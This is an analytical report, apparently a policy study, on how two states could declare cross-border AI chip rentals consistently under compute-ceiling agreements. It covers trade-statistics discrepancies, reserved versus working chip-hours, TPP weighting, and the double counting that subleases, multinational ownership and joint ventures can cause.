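Canada and China are not an unusual pair. Linsi, Burgoon and Mügge use IMF data for 1950 to 2014 and find a median discrepancy of 23.6 percent and a mean of 34.5 percent. Each discrepancy is a percentage of the two records' sum, so it looks smaller than it would as a percentage of either record alone. The larger record is about 62 percent higher than the smaller one at the median discrepancy and about twice as high at the mean.

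The average discrepancy rose from 24.9 percent in the 1950s to 37.1 percent in the 2000s. Some of the increase probably came from new countries entering the data, because the average for pairs of countries with records for the whole period rose only from 29.9 to 31.5 percent. Still, better statistical systems have not eliminated the problem. Even Dutch and German records of Dutch exports to Germany differed by more than 20 percent on average between 1995 and 2014. *The Problem with Trade Measurement in International Relations* (2023), the published version of the study, also describes discrepancies as large and pervasive.

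The median weights small and large flows equally, and small flows tend to have relatively larger discrepancies, so it overstates the uncertainty about trade between major partners. But Linsi and colleagues can't explain a substantial part of the discrepancies even with their most comprehensive statistical models, so an analyst can't correct for them just by subtracting the expected gap for each pair of countries.

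About 808,000 of the flows in their data had both an export and an import figure. In roughly 290,000 of those cases, the IMF had derived one figure from the other, so any agreement between the two is not evidence of accuracy.

Alvarez, De Vera and colleagues compare 210 trade flows among 15 economies in Asia and the Pacific. They use a rule of thumb from earlier research that counts records as accurate if they differ by up to 20 percent of the importer's figure. The discrepancy exceeded that limit in 99 flows in 2010 and in 78, or 37 percent, in 2019. A pair of records with the median discrepancy in the study by Linsi and colleagues would also exceed it, because the difference would be 38 percent of the importer's figure if the importer's was higher and 62 percent if the exporter's was.

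Trading hubs account for much of the discrepancy in Asia. In 2019, Hong Kong contributed about 39 percent of the total and Singapore 11 percent. Singapore recorded $41.2 billion of exports to Malaysia that year, while Malaysia recorded $21.6 billion of imports from Singapore. South Korea, by contrast, had discrepancies above 20 percent with only two of its 14 export partners. Alvarez and colleagues attribute the hubs' discrepancies partly to goods that pass through them from elsewhere. This matters for compute because the main hosts of foreign customers may also be places where many intermediaries do business.

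Statisticians have worked hard on these gaps. By 2015, at least 50 countries had compared their records with their partners', according to the IMF's *Revisiting Global Asymmetries* (2015). IMF staff considered these comparisons more promising than studying world totals, which combine too many transactions to reveal what causes the gaps.

### Services between the United States and Britain

An American company's advice to a British client doesn't pass through customs as a container of goods does, so statistical offices rely largely on surveys of the companies involved. They generally find exporters more easily than importers, because a few large firms often sell most of a service, while the buyers may be small firms or individuals anywhere in the economy. Recorded services exports therefore tend to exceed recorded imports, and they consistently do so for the world as a whole.

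The United States and Britain are an extreme case, even though both have strong statistical offices. Each country's statistics show it selling more services to the other than it buys. ONS (2018) reported a British surplus of £22.5 billion for 2016, while the American figures showed a US surplus of £10.4 billion. The table gives the underlying figures from Garber and colleagues in billions of dollars, including those for the category that covers computer services, where cloud rentals belong.

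| Flow in 2016 | Exporter's figure | Importer's figure | Gap | Gap relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, US to UK | 65.7 | 40.2 | 25.5 | 48% |
| All services, UK to US | 70.6 | 51.7 | 18.9 | 31% |
| Telecommunications, computer and information services, US to UK | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 46% |
| Telecommunications, computer and information services, UK to US | 5.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 82% |

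The exporter's figure is higher in every row, as one would expect if both offices find sellers more easily than buyers. For British computer and related services, the exporter's figure is more than twice the importer's.

ONS and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) began a new investigation in 2017, starting with their definitions. BEA counts Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man as part of Britain, while ONS does not. ONS includes some bank services that customers pay for through interest rates instead of fees, and BEA leaves them out. ONS also counts dealers' earnings on financial trading as exports of services, which BEA doesn't capture. In 2016, these two financial items accounted for $2.6 billion and $3.9 billion of British exports to the United States.

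The definitional differences that the offices could quantify explained about 35 percent of the gap on British exports in 2016, and about 30 percent in 2014 and 2015. For American exports, applying the same definitions on both sides would have made the gap about 5 percent larger. For both directions combined, it would have reduced the 2016 gap of $44 billion by about $5 billion, or 12 percent. *A tale of two surpluses*, a press report in AJOT, gives a similar share, saying that ONS could account for £4 billion of a £33 billion discrepancy.

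Even that modest success is uncertain, because the estimates rely on ONS data and BEA might get a different number if it measured the same services. The offices also could not estimate the effect of Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. In earlier work on the United States and Canada, definitions likewise explained only a small part of the discrepancy in services. Different data sources, incomplete samples and uncertainty about the partner country mattered more.

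Which country is recorded as the partner may matter a lot in the British case too. If an American firm sells a service to the German affiliate of a company with headquarters in Britain, the American firm may report a sale to Britain while the affiliate reports the purchase in Germany. In 2015, the American figure for services exports to the EU was $228.4 billion, almost the same as the EU's import figure of $227.9 billion. But the American figure for exports to Britain was $28.2 billion higher than Britain's import figure, and the one for the Netherlands was $15.4 billion lower than the Dutch figure. Garber and colleagues suggest that the United States may be recording some sales to Britain that belong to other EU countries. If so, the total was right but the national figures were wrong, and an agreement with national ceilings would rely on the national figures.

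For 2024, ONS still puts the total discrepancy with the United States, including Puerto Rico, at £76.2 billion, of which £62.2 billion concerns British exports. It labels the whole amount "definitional" because the two countries define British territory differently, but the existence of that difference doesn't show that it explains all £76.2 billion. When ONS compares only the types of service that both countries report consistently, some discrepancies shrink much more than others. The one on British exports to the United States hardly changes, at £62.3 billion, while the one on British imports falls from £14.0 billion to £3.8 billion. For British imports from Switzerland, the same step removes almost the entire £10.4 billion discrepancy.

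Ireland's services trade with Britain may be the closest parallel to cloud computing. In 2024, Ireland's recorded services exports to Britain were more than three times Britain's recorded services imports from Ireland, a gap of £30.5 billion. Telecommunications, computer and information services accounted for £18.5 billion of it. Many American technology companies run their European sales through Ireland, so some British customers may think they are buying from the United States when the seller is Irish. ONS does not establish that this mistake explains the gap, but a company that rents chips through a cloud provider could easily make it too.

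### Which causes would affect compute declarations?

Freight and insurance would not make the host's and renter's records of AI compute disagree, because nobody ships the chips to the customer. Exchange rates and prices would not cause disagreement either if both states declared chip-hours, but they could if one state estimated its chip-hours from payments. Differences in trade system should mostly disappear too, unless a host left out data centers in its special economic zones.

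Timing would matter less than it does for goods, because chip-hours don't spend weeks in transit, but it could still cause large temporary gaps. In the earlier example, customers in state B rented 45,800 chips from state A, or about 100 million chip-hours a quarter. Suppose A records the hours as they pass, while B records them from invoices that arrive a month later. In the first quarter, A declares 100 million and B only about 67 million. The quarterly figures then agree until the rental ends, when B declares the missing 33 million.

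Reporting thresholds would matter more. If 1,000 small companies in B each rent 20 chips for the quarter from one cloud provider in A, the provider reports all 43.7 million chip-hours. But if B only requires declarations from companies that rent at least 50 chips, B records none of those hours. The host's figure would then be higher, as in services trade. The effect should be smaller for the largest training runs, since few companies can afford them and a government could find most of those customers.

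The partner problem applies to compute almost unchanged, and it gets worse when a provider in Singapore bills for chips in Malaysia. Classification problems apply too. One state might declare H100s and the other B200s for the same rental, or one might include a cloud service that the other doesn't regard as chip rental.

Confidentiality could be a bigger problem than in ordinary trade because there are so few large cloud providers. If a host has only one, the host's national total is that company's business data. Legal limits on exchanging company data helped prevent BEA and ONS from fully reconciling their figures after an earlier study in 2006. According to the IMF, European statisticians overcame the confidentiality problem for foreign investment and now compare individual transactions.

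There are no paired declarations to study, so the size of the gap between two honest records is a guess. Compute has advantages over other services: a physical unit, detailed billing records and a small number of large sellers. But the goods comparison between Canada and China came within $0.5 billion only because Canada knew both where its imports were made and where they had been shipped from. A renting state that knows only who sent the invoice would be closer to Britain's position with Ireland, and a gap of tens of percent would not be surprising.

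## What must both states declare for the figures to be comparable?

Two states can agree on definitions before they exchange figures. For compute rentals, the most important definition is what counts as an hour of use. In the earlier example, customers in state B rent 45,800 H100-class chips from state A for a 91-day quarter, or about 100 million chip-hours. State A declares all 100 million, because its provider set the chips aside for B's customers and charged for them. State B asks its companies how long the chips were working, and declares 60 million. The two declarations differ by 40 million chip-hours, even though both are true.

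### Reserved hours and working hours

A gap of this size is realistic. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of 756 Nvidia chips in a university cluster every second for 31 days. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the chips worked for 61 percent of the time that the jobs held them. For another 15 percent, a program was loaded but almost inactive, and for the remaining 24 percent, no program was loaded, for instance because a job was still downloading a model. These shares may not carry over to large rentals, because a company paying commercial rates for 45,800 chips has a strong reason to waste less time.

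If both states declare reserved and working hours separately, the gap disappears. The table is in millions of chip-hours.

| What the states compare | A declares | B declares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undefined figure | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| Reserved hours | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Working hours | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Only the reserved hours should enter the national compute account. The account starts from K, the chip-hours that a state's chips could supply, so the host has to subtract capacity, not usage. If A subtracts the 100 million hours reserved and B adds only the 60 million used, the two accounts sum to 178.4 million instead of 218.4 million, and 40 million chip-hours of capacity are missing from both. If both states enter 60 million, the sum is right, but A's account includes 40 million idle hours that its own companies could not have used.

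Working hours are still worth declaring because they show how much of a rental is unexplained. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which a data center keeps a registry of its chips' activities and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Forty million unexplained H100 hours would be more than enough for one. At a third of the chips' peak speed, they supply about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly five times the amount at which developers must notify the European Commission of a training run. A declaration that those hours were idle therefore needs evidence.

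"Reserved" should mean that the customer has the exclusive right to use a chip, whether it signed a three-year contract or started the machine a minute ago. Cloud companies also sell discount commitments, in which a customer promises to buy a certain amount in return for a lower price and, as Microsoft explains, pays for whatever it doesn't use. Such a promise doesn't necessarily set any chips aside, so the provider may be able to rent them to somebody else. If the states counted both the unused commitment and the second rental, they would count the same chips twice.

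### What do the meters measure?

The working hours come from telemetry, the activity readings that software collects from the chips, and they depend heavily on the definition of idleness. Lei and colleagues count a chip as idle if, for at least five seconds, its computing and memory activity stays below 5 percent and its data traffic stays below 1 gigabyte a second. By that definition, chips with a program loaded were idle about 19 percent of the time. The share rises to 23.8 percent with a one-second minimum and falls to 15.6 percent with a ten-second minimum.

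Suppose B's customers had programs loaded for 76 million of their 100 million reserved hours, the same share as in the university cluster. A one-second rule would give 57.9 million working hours and a ten-second rule 64.1 million. Two states measuring the same chips could therefore report totals that differ by 6.2 million chip-hours. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) counts a chip as idle only if its utilization stays below 5 percent for 30 minutes. A chip that alternated between 20 minutes of work and 20 minutes of inactivity would never be idle under that definition, but it would be idle half the time under the five-second rule.

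Idle time also depends on the type of work. In the university cluster, chips answering live requests were idle for 61 percent of the time they had a program loaded, compared with 12 to 13 percent for training and for processing data in batches. So the states can't use one standard ratio to convert reserved hours into working hours.

Utilization is a separate quantity. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports an average compute utilization of 29 percent for 319 A100 chips monitored at a university for ten days in fall 2024. This is the share of the chips' processor units that were active, averaged over time. A chip with ten of its 108 units busy for an hour has a utilization of 9 percent, but the 5 percent rule counts it as working for the whole hour.

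Nvidia's standard monitoring program, the most common tool, can also mislead because it reports the share of time in which anything is running on the chip. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a job using only one of 108 units could register as 100 percent utilization, so they used a more detailed Nvidia counter.

*The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports the lowest published figure, an average utilization of 0.11 percent for 14 H100s over 18 days, although programs occupied up to 79 gigabytes of memory on them. Fourteen chips are far too few to generalize from, but they do show that a record of which chips were switched on gives almost no information about how much work they did.

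Cluster schedulers, the programs that assign chips to jobs, are a better source for how long each job held its chips, but their logs have to record actual start and end times, not just the durations users requested. In the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, only about 20 percent of requested durations were within a factor of two of the real ones. The logs also leave out chips that the customer reserved but never assigned to a job, so their totals will usually fall between the reserved and the working hours.

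Billing records are the natural source for reserved hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that providers bill for on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours, and for reserved machines in units from days to months. It also reports that no major provider had published its exact procedures for measuring and invoicing use. FOCUS (2025), which sets a common standard for billing data, likewise says that providers have used their own formats and inconsistent terminology.

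Even a standardized bill contains several quantities that an official could mistake for chip-hours. In an example from Microsoft, the same usage correctly appears as 0.24 blocks of 100 hours, as 24 hours and as 6 "normalized hours", which adjust for the size of the machine. In one of FOCUS's *Examples*, a day's records contain one row for the purchase of a commitment, at $402,960, and 24 hourly rows for its use, each with a billed cost of zero. The purchase row covers the whole term and the hourly rows cover parts of it, so adding up the committed quantities in all 25 rows would count some hours twice.

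The word "used" can also mislead. A field in Microsoft's *Data dictionary* separates the part of a commitment that the customer consumed from the part it didn't. A machine can consume a commitment just by being switched on, so this field doesn't distinguish working chips from idle ones. Officials should take working hours from telemetry and never from this field.

Providers may also depart from the standard. Nebius, a cloud company, warns its customers that they can't link the adjustment rows in its billing export to particular commitments and shouldn't try to reconcile them. For a national declaration, it would be safer to ignore the charges and add up the hours each machine was assigned to the customer.

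### Which chip, and at what precision?

The states also need a way to weight different chips, and TPP is the obvious candidate. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, shows that applicants for export licenses must already calculate it. The formula is

TPP = 2 × M × b

where

- M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second;
- b is the length in bits of the numbers it is working on.

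A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Manufacturers' published speeds already include this factor, so one multiplies the published speed by the bit length. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest result counts.

The University of Tübingen, which runs H100s in its computing cluster, lists their speed at 16 bits as 1,979 trillion operations per second. This figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data, and the speed without it is half as high. TPP uses the lower speed:

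989.5 × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832 again. At 64 bits, which some scientific work requires, it runs at only 67 trillion operations per second, and 67 × 64 gives 4,288. A state that based its figures on 64-bit work would therefore report about a quarter of the chip's official rating. A state that forgot to remove the sparsity shortcut would report twice the official rating.

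The name "H100" isn't precise enough either. The university's figures are for the SXM version, which fits into a special socket. The PCIe version, on a standard card, reaches 1,513 trillion operations per second with sparsity, which gives a TPP of 12,104, 24 percent less than the SXM version. For 100 million chip-hours, confusing the two creates an error equal to 24 million hours on the SXM version.

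It would be enough for both states to declare the exact chip model and look up its TPP in a table they have both accepted, without declaring the precision at which customers actually worked. Heim and colleagues found that providers can't normally inspect their customers' code or data, and Lei and colleagues note that some of the counters that distinguish between precisions are unavailable on some chips.

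Both states should still declare each model's hours separately, because errors can cancel out in a weighted total. Suppose state B's customers rent 60 million H100 hours and 20 million B200 hours. With a TPP of 36,000, a B200 counts as 2.27 H100s. State A omits 10 million B200 hours, and state B omits 22.7 million H100 hours. The table is in millions.

| | Actual | A declares | B declares | Gap |
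|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 hours | 60 | 60 | 37.3 | +22.7 |
| B200 hours | 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Total in H100-equivalent hours | 105.5 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 0 |

Both totals are 22 percent too low, so they match. Errors will rarely cancel this neatly, but partial cancellation can still make a large problem look small. If both states report H100s and B200s on separate lines, both omissions become visible.

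### Shared chips, small rentals and broken chips

A provider can also divide one chip among several customers. PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a distributor's data sheet, gives a maximum of seven parts per chip. If seven customers each rent one part for the quarter, the host state counts one chip and 2,184 chip-hours. If each customer reports "one GPU", the renting state counts seven chips and 15,288 chip-hours.

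Declaring fractions solves this if both states calculate them the same way. Each of the seven parts has 10 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, so it is an eighth of the chip by memory but a seventh by number of parts. Sevenths are preferable because the seven parts then add up to a whole chip. The fractions should come from the provider's record of what it assigned to each customer. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), the software that splits up chips hides low-level readings, which makes it difficult to attribute use to a particular customer.

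Time zones cause a smaller error. Suppose A's clocks run 13 hours behind B's, and the rental starts at midnight on the first day of B's quarter. A then records the first 13 hours, or about 595,000 chip-hours, in the previous quarter. If both states use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the difference disappears. They should also assign each hour to the quarter in which it occurred, whatever the date on the invoice.

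A minimum size for declarations is sensible, because very small rentals, such as one chip for an afternoon, don't need a treaty record. But a minimum can exaggerate small differences between records. If it is 1 million chip-hours a quarter, a provider might record 1.01 million for a customer that records 0.99 million. The real difference is 20,000 chip-hours, but only the host declares the rental, so the gap between the declared figures is 1.01 million. To avoid this, the treaty could require a state to look up any rental that its partner has declared, even if its own figure is below the minimum. The minimum should also apply to the total that one customer rents from one provider, so that splitting a contract doesn't exempt it from declaration. The 12 million TPP threshold in the US rule isn't a good substitute, because it ignores duration.

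Failed chips distort the figures mainly if a state counts serial numbers. Suppose 1 percent of the 45,800 chips fail during the quarter and the provider replaces them. If A lists both the old and new chips and counts each for the full quarter, its declaration is 1 million chip-hours too high. The simplest rule is to count server slots and exclude the time between a chip's failure and when its replacement starts working. Spare chips stay in the host's account until the provider assigns them to a customer. A provider might refund its customer for a failure without changing the hours on the invoice, so both states should declare how many hours they deducted for failures.

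### Two records, or two copies of one?

Even if both states follow all these definitions, matching figures may be weak evidence that either is correct. If B's customer copies the hours from its invoice, both declarations come from the provider's meter. A match would then show that the customer copied the hours correctly, but not that the meter was accurate.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | Does the customer have it? | Do the two sides measure independently? |
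|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and invoice | Yes | Yes | No, they share the same documents |
| Chip inventory and repairs | Yes | Not normally | No |
| Power use and network traffic of the cluster | Yes | Not normally | No |
| Chip activity | Some providers do | Yes, if it controls the machines | Partly, because both read the same counters |
| Job log | Only if it runs the scheduler | Yes, if it runs its own scheduler | Yes, if the customer's log is its own |
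| Code and data | Not normally | Yes | No |

The provider's side of the table largely follows Heim and colleagues, who drew on privacy policies and interviews with six providers. They consider it very difficult or impossible for customers to alter the technical information behind the bills, such as the hardware requested and the hours used. The host therefore has a good record, but the customer's government has to trust a foreign company's figures unless its own companies keep separate logs.

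A customer with 45,800 chips could easily store such logs. The monitoring software that Lei and colleagues used produced 20 to 100 megabytes of compressed data per server per day. With eight chips per server, the customer would need 5,725 servers, which would produce between 10 and 52 terabytes in a quarter. The software matched each reading to a job by its timestamp, so the customer would have a record of which chips it held and when.

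This evidence isn't fully independent, because the chip's counters come from the manufacturer and the provider often controls the software underneath the customer's programs. Some customers can't collect it at all. A company that pays a provider to train a model may never have access to the machines, and so have only the invoice. The declaration should therefore state where each figure came from, so that nobody mistakes a copied invoice for a second measurement. The FOCUS (2026) billing standard already has a metadata entry for the "data generator".

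### A minimum declaration form

The form below is a suggestion and does not come from any treaty, law or published proposal. Each state would fill in one form for every rental above the minimum size, with a separate line for each chip model and data center. The last column shows what A and B would enter for the rental in the example.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring state and role | Host state or renting state | A as host, B as renting state |
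| Partner state | The state on the other side of the rental | B on A's form, A on B's |
| Rental code | A code that the provider and the customer put in their contract | The same on both forms |
| Location | The data center where the chips stand | One site in A |
| Period | The calendar quarter, in UTC | 1 April to 30 June |
| Chip | Exact model and version | H100 SXM |
| Number of chips | Average over the quarter, with shared chips as fractions | 45,800 |
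| Reserved chip-hours | Hours of exclusive access, after deductions for failures | 100,027,200 |
| Deducted hours | Hours lost to failures and repairs | 0 |
| Working chip-hours | Hours above the agreed activity threshold | 60 million |
| Source of the reserved hours | Billing system, customer's own log or invoice | Billing system for A, customer's log for B |
| Source of the working hours | Telemetry tool, sampling interval and idle rule | Readings every second, five-second rule |
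| Revision | Version, date and reason for any change | First version |

The form has no field for TPP, because anyone can calculate it from the chip model and the hours. For rentals below the minimum size, each state would also declare one total per partner state and chip model. The host's total would probably be better, because its providers bill even their smallest customers.

B's customer could fill in most of these fields without the provider's help, since software on a rented machine can normally identify the chip model and record when the machine was available. The customer would usually have to rely on the provider for the location and for hours lost to repairs. The partner state is harder for both sides to identify, because the company that signs the contract may not be the final customer.

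## How do subleases and multinational companies cause double counting?

A company that rents chips from a data center may sublease them to someone else, or it may belong to a group run from another country. Either way, two governments can each have a good reason to declare the same chip-hours. Trade statisticians face a similar problem because many goods reach their buyers through a third country.

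### Goods that pass through a hub

Re-exports, goods that a country imports and then exports again without much processing, cause mismatches because exporters record the destination while importers record the country of origin. American and Mexican figures for US semiconductor exports to Mexico differed by about $10.2 billion in 2024, according to the OECD. Re-exports make up roughly 90 percent of Hong Kong's exports, and mainland China is a main source and destination for them.

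The OECD tries to correct for this in its balanced trade dataset by assigning re-exports to the country that produced the goods. This is simple if the hub reports the value, destination and origin of its re-exports, but only about 30 percent of countries report the value and destination, and around 20 percent also report the origin. If only the origin is missing, the OECD infers the most likely one from the hub's other trade. If a hub reports no re-exports, the OECD looks for what it calls "symmetric asymmetries", gaps of similar size and opposite sign.

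In an invented example, a trader in Singapore buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan and sells them to Thailand at the same price. The table is in millions of dollars.

| Flow | Exporter records | Importer records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Singapore | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Singapore to Thailand | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| Taiwan to Thailand | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The two opposite gaps suggest that the chips Thailand recorded as Taiwanese came through Singapore. The table also shows double counting, because recorded exports total $200 million although Taiwan made only $100 million of chips. The OECD therefore publishes one balanced figure that includes re-exports and another that removes them.

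Some differences remain after these corrections. *The OECD Balanced International Merchandise Trade Dataset (BIMTS)*, a technical paper by Cassimon, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), describes a final step that balances the remaining figures mechanically, using a measure of how well each country reports. The re-exports that the OECD can identify were worth about $905 billion in 2024, or 4.0 percent of world goods exports, up from 1.5 percent in 1995, though part of that increase may reflect better data.

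Rented chips stay in the host state, so their origin is known, but their final user may not be. A national compute account would have to reassign chip-hours to that user, whereas the OECD reassigns trade to the original producer.

### A rental that passes through a third state

In the earlier example, customers in state B rented 45,800 chips in state A. Now suppose that a company in state C rents 20,000 of those chips from the provider in A and subleases them to a company in B. These 20,000 chips supply 43.7 million chip-hours a quarter. Customers in B rent the other 25,800 chips directly, for 56.3 million chip-hours a quarter. Neither B nor C has any AI chips of its own.

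The states could attribute a rental to the state of the company that signs with the provider (the first-customer rule) or to the state of the last company that controls what the chips run (the final-user rule). The table shows what each state would declare, in millions of chip-hours. In the "mixed" row, A and C follow the first-customer rule and B follows the final-user rule.

| Rule | A declares | C declares | B declares |
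|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 43.7 out to C, 56.3 out to B | 43.7 in from A | 56.3 in from A |
| Final user | 100 out to B | Nothing | 100 in from A |
| Mixed | 43.7 out to C, 56.3 out to B | 43.7 in from A | 100 in from A |
| Every contract | 43.7 out to C, 56.3 out to B | 43.7 in from A, 43.7 out to B | 43.7 in from C, 56.3 in from A |

These declarations produce the following accounts.

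| Rule | A's account | C's account | B's account | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 118.4 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 218.4 |
| Final user | 118.4 | 0 | 100 | 218.4 |
| Mixed | 118.4 | 43.7 | 100 | 262.1 |
| Every contract | 118.4 | 0 | 100 | 218.4 |

The mixed case counts the same 43.7 million chip-hours for both B and C, so the accounts add up to 20 percent more compute than exists. Both governments reported honestly, since C's government counted a rental that its company signed and B's government counted chips that its company used. Mixing the rules the other way leaves those hours out of the accounts. If A and C follow the final-user rule but B follows the first-customer rule, A subtracts 100 million chip-hours, B adds only 56.3 million, and C adds nothing.

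The first-customer rule gives the right sum but attributes to C compute that C's company only passed on. B's companies use 100 million chip-hours, but B's account shows only 56.3 million. A state near its ceiling could exploit this openly, without front companies, as long as C had room under its own.

Declaring every contract gives the right sum and charges the right state. It requires one more term in the national compute account:

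N = K − H + R − O

Here O is the number of chip-hours, on chips located outside the state, that the state's companies rent on to customers abroad. C adds the 43.7 million chip-hours its company rents and subtracts the 43.7 million it rents on. If the company finds customers for only 18,000 of its 20,000 chips, the remaining 4.4 million chip-hours stay in C's account, which seems fair because the company has the exclusive right to use them.

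The OECD's search for opposite gaps would help in some cases. Suppose A follows the first-customer rule while B and C both follow the final-user rule. A's declaration to C then has no match, which leaves a gap of +43.7 million, and B declares 43.7 million more from A than A declares to B, which leaves a gap of −43.7 million. The two opposite gaps suggest a chain through C. But in the mixed case, where the rental is double counted, C also declares it, so A's and C's figures match and B's gap has no opposite to reveal the chain.

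### Chains that companies have already built

Tencent's reported $1.2 billion rental from Datasection, a Tokyo cloud firm, consisted of two contracts for chips in two countries. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) describes a three-year, $406 million contract for a data center in Osaka with 5,000 B200s. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) describes another three-year contract, originally worth $800 million, for a data center in Sydney. When Datasection switched the Sydney order from B200s to the newer B300s in December 2025, the price rose to $891 million plus a $74 million setup fee.

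Datasection signed both contracts through NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo company founded in 2022, rather than directly with the user. It describes the final customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, identified the customer as Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter. *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (w.media, 2026) reports that Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied this, and that NowNaw accounted for 30.5 billion of Datasection's 33.6 billion yen in revenue in the year to March 2026.

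This example assumes that the press reports are right and that Tencent uses the chips from China. The provider in Osaka, Datasection, and its direct customer, NowNaw, are both Japanese. If Japan's government asked only data center operators about their customers, Datasection could truthfully report a Japanese customer. Japan's account would then include the 10.9 million chip-hours that 5,000 chips supply in a quarter. If China declared Tencent's use, its account would include the same hours. To avoid this double counting, Japan would have to collect declarations from intermediaries such as NowNaw as well as from data centers.

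The Sydney contract creates a stranger problem. According to w.media, the site was due to start operating in phases from July 2026, with about 10,000 B300s in a building owned by DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, a property trust. At full use, the chips would supply 21.8 million chip-hours a quarter. If Datasection owns them directly rather than through an Australian subsidiary, no contract for the chips has an Australian party. The only cross-border rental is between NowNaw in Japan and Tencent in China. The table shows, in millions of chip-hours, how this rental and the chips would affect each account.

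| What the states declare | Australia | Japan | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rental contracts | +21.8 | −21.8 | +21.8 | 21.8 |
| Contracts, plus Datasection's use of its own chips abroad | 0 | 0 | +21.8 | 21.8 |

In the first row, Australia keeps compute that it can't use, and Japan subtracts chips that were never in its account. Japan could then install another 10,000 B300s under its ceiling without raising its total. The sum is correct in both rows, so adding up the accounts wouldn't reveal the mistake. To correct it, Australia would have to declare the chips as an outflow to Japan, and Japan would have to declare them as an inflow, even though Datasection doesn't pay anyone to rent them.

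INF Tech's rental in Indonesia involves more parties but is easier to account for. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, the server maker Aivres sold 32 racks with 2,304 chips to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Aivres had already found INF Tech to rent them. Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, reportedly sent representatives to the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract.

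Aivres never rented the chips, so there is only one rental to declare. Indonesia should declare about 5 million chip-hours a quarter rented out to China, and China should declare the same amount rented from Indonesia. If researchers at Fudan used some of the chips, the national accounts wouldn't change, because both users are in China. The number of borders a rental crosses therefore matters more than the number of companies in the deal.

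### Which state does a customer belong to?

Even with no intermediary, the states may disagree about the customer's nationality. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists the contractual customer, the company that ultimately benefits and the headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent as separate things to check under the new US rule. For a national account, the states could attribute a customer in three ways:

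- to the state where the company that signed the contract is registered;
- to the state where that company has its headquarters;
- to the state where its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters.

The table applies these tests to three invented cases. The chips are in state A in all three. State D is a fourth state.

| Case | Contracting company | Headquarters | Ultimate parent |
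|---|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary in C, owned by a company in B, rents chips | C | C | B |
| A joint venture run from C, half owned by a company in B and half by one in D, rents chips | C | C | B and D, or neither |
| A company in B uses chips in its own data center | No answer | B | B |

Whether the subsidiary's compute should count toward B or C depends largely on the purpose of the agreement. If the agreement is meant to limit the compute that a state's companies control, counting it toward B is better, because the ultimate parent there can usually tell the subsidiary what to do with the chips. If it counted toward C instead, B's companies could avoid their state's ceiling by opening offices in C. But if the subsidiary employs 500 engineers in C and mostly serves customers there, counting its compute toward C is simpler and arguably fairer, because C's government can regulate it directly,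 whereas B's government might have no legal power to demand its records.

If B and C use different tests, the hours are counted twice or not at all. B might ask its companies for figures covering their whole group, while C asks every company registered on its territory. If a company in B had a subsidiary registered in C with 20,000 chips, both states would count the same 43.7 million chip-hours. The total would be too high even though the subsidiary had sublet none of them.

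Attributing companies by place of registration can give odd results. Aolani Cloud planned to rent 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and has a Cayman Islands holding structure, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. If the states attributed Aolani to where its holding company is registered, 78.6 million chip-hours a quarter would pass through the Cayman Islands' account. A company's headquarters is harder to define than its registered address, but it is more likely to be where someone decides how to use the chips.

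### Joint ventures

US export controls offer a precedent for how to treat joint ventures. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to any company in which they own 50 percent or more, according to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025). The rule counts direct and indirect ownership and adds blacklisted owners' shares together. If those owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. According to the official text in the Federal Register (2025), the 50 percent standard follows longstanding Treasury practice, so many companies already check ownership this way.

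The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*, PRIA's online summary of federal notices.

A threshold like this works for deciding whether to restrict a company, because a company can be restricted on the basis of two owners at once, but it works badly for deciding how much compute to attribute to each state. The joint venture owned equally by companies in B and D would meet the 50 percent test for both. If it rented 20,000 chips, B and D would each count the same 43.7 million chip-hours, for a total of 87.4 million. If owners in three states held 40, 35 and 25 percent, no state would reach the threshold, so none would count the chip-hours.

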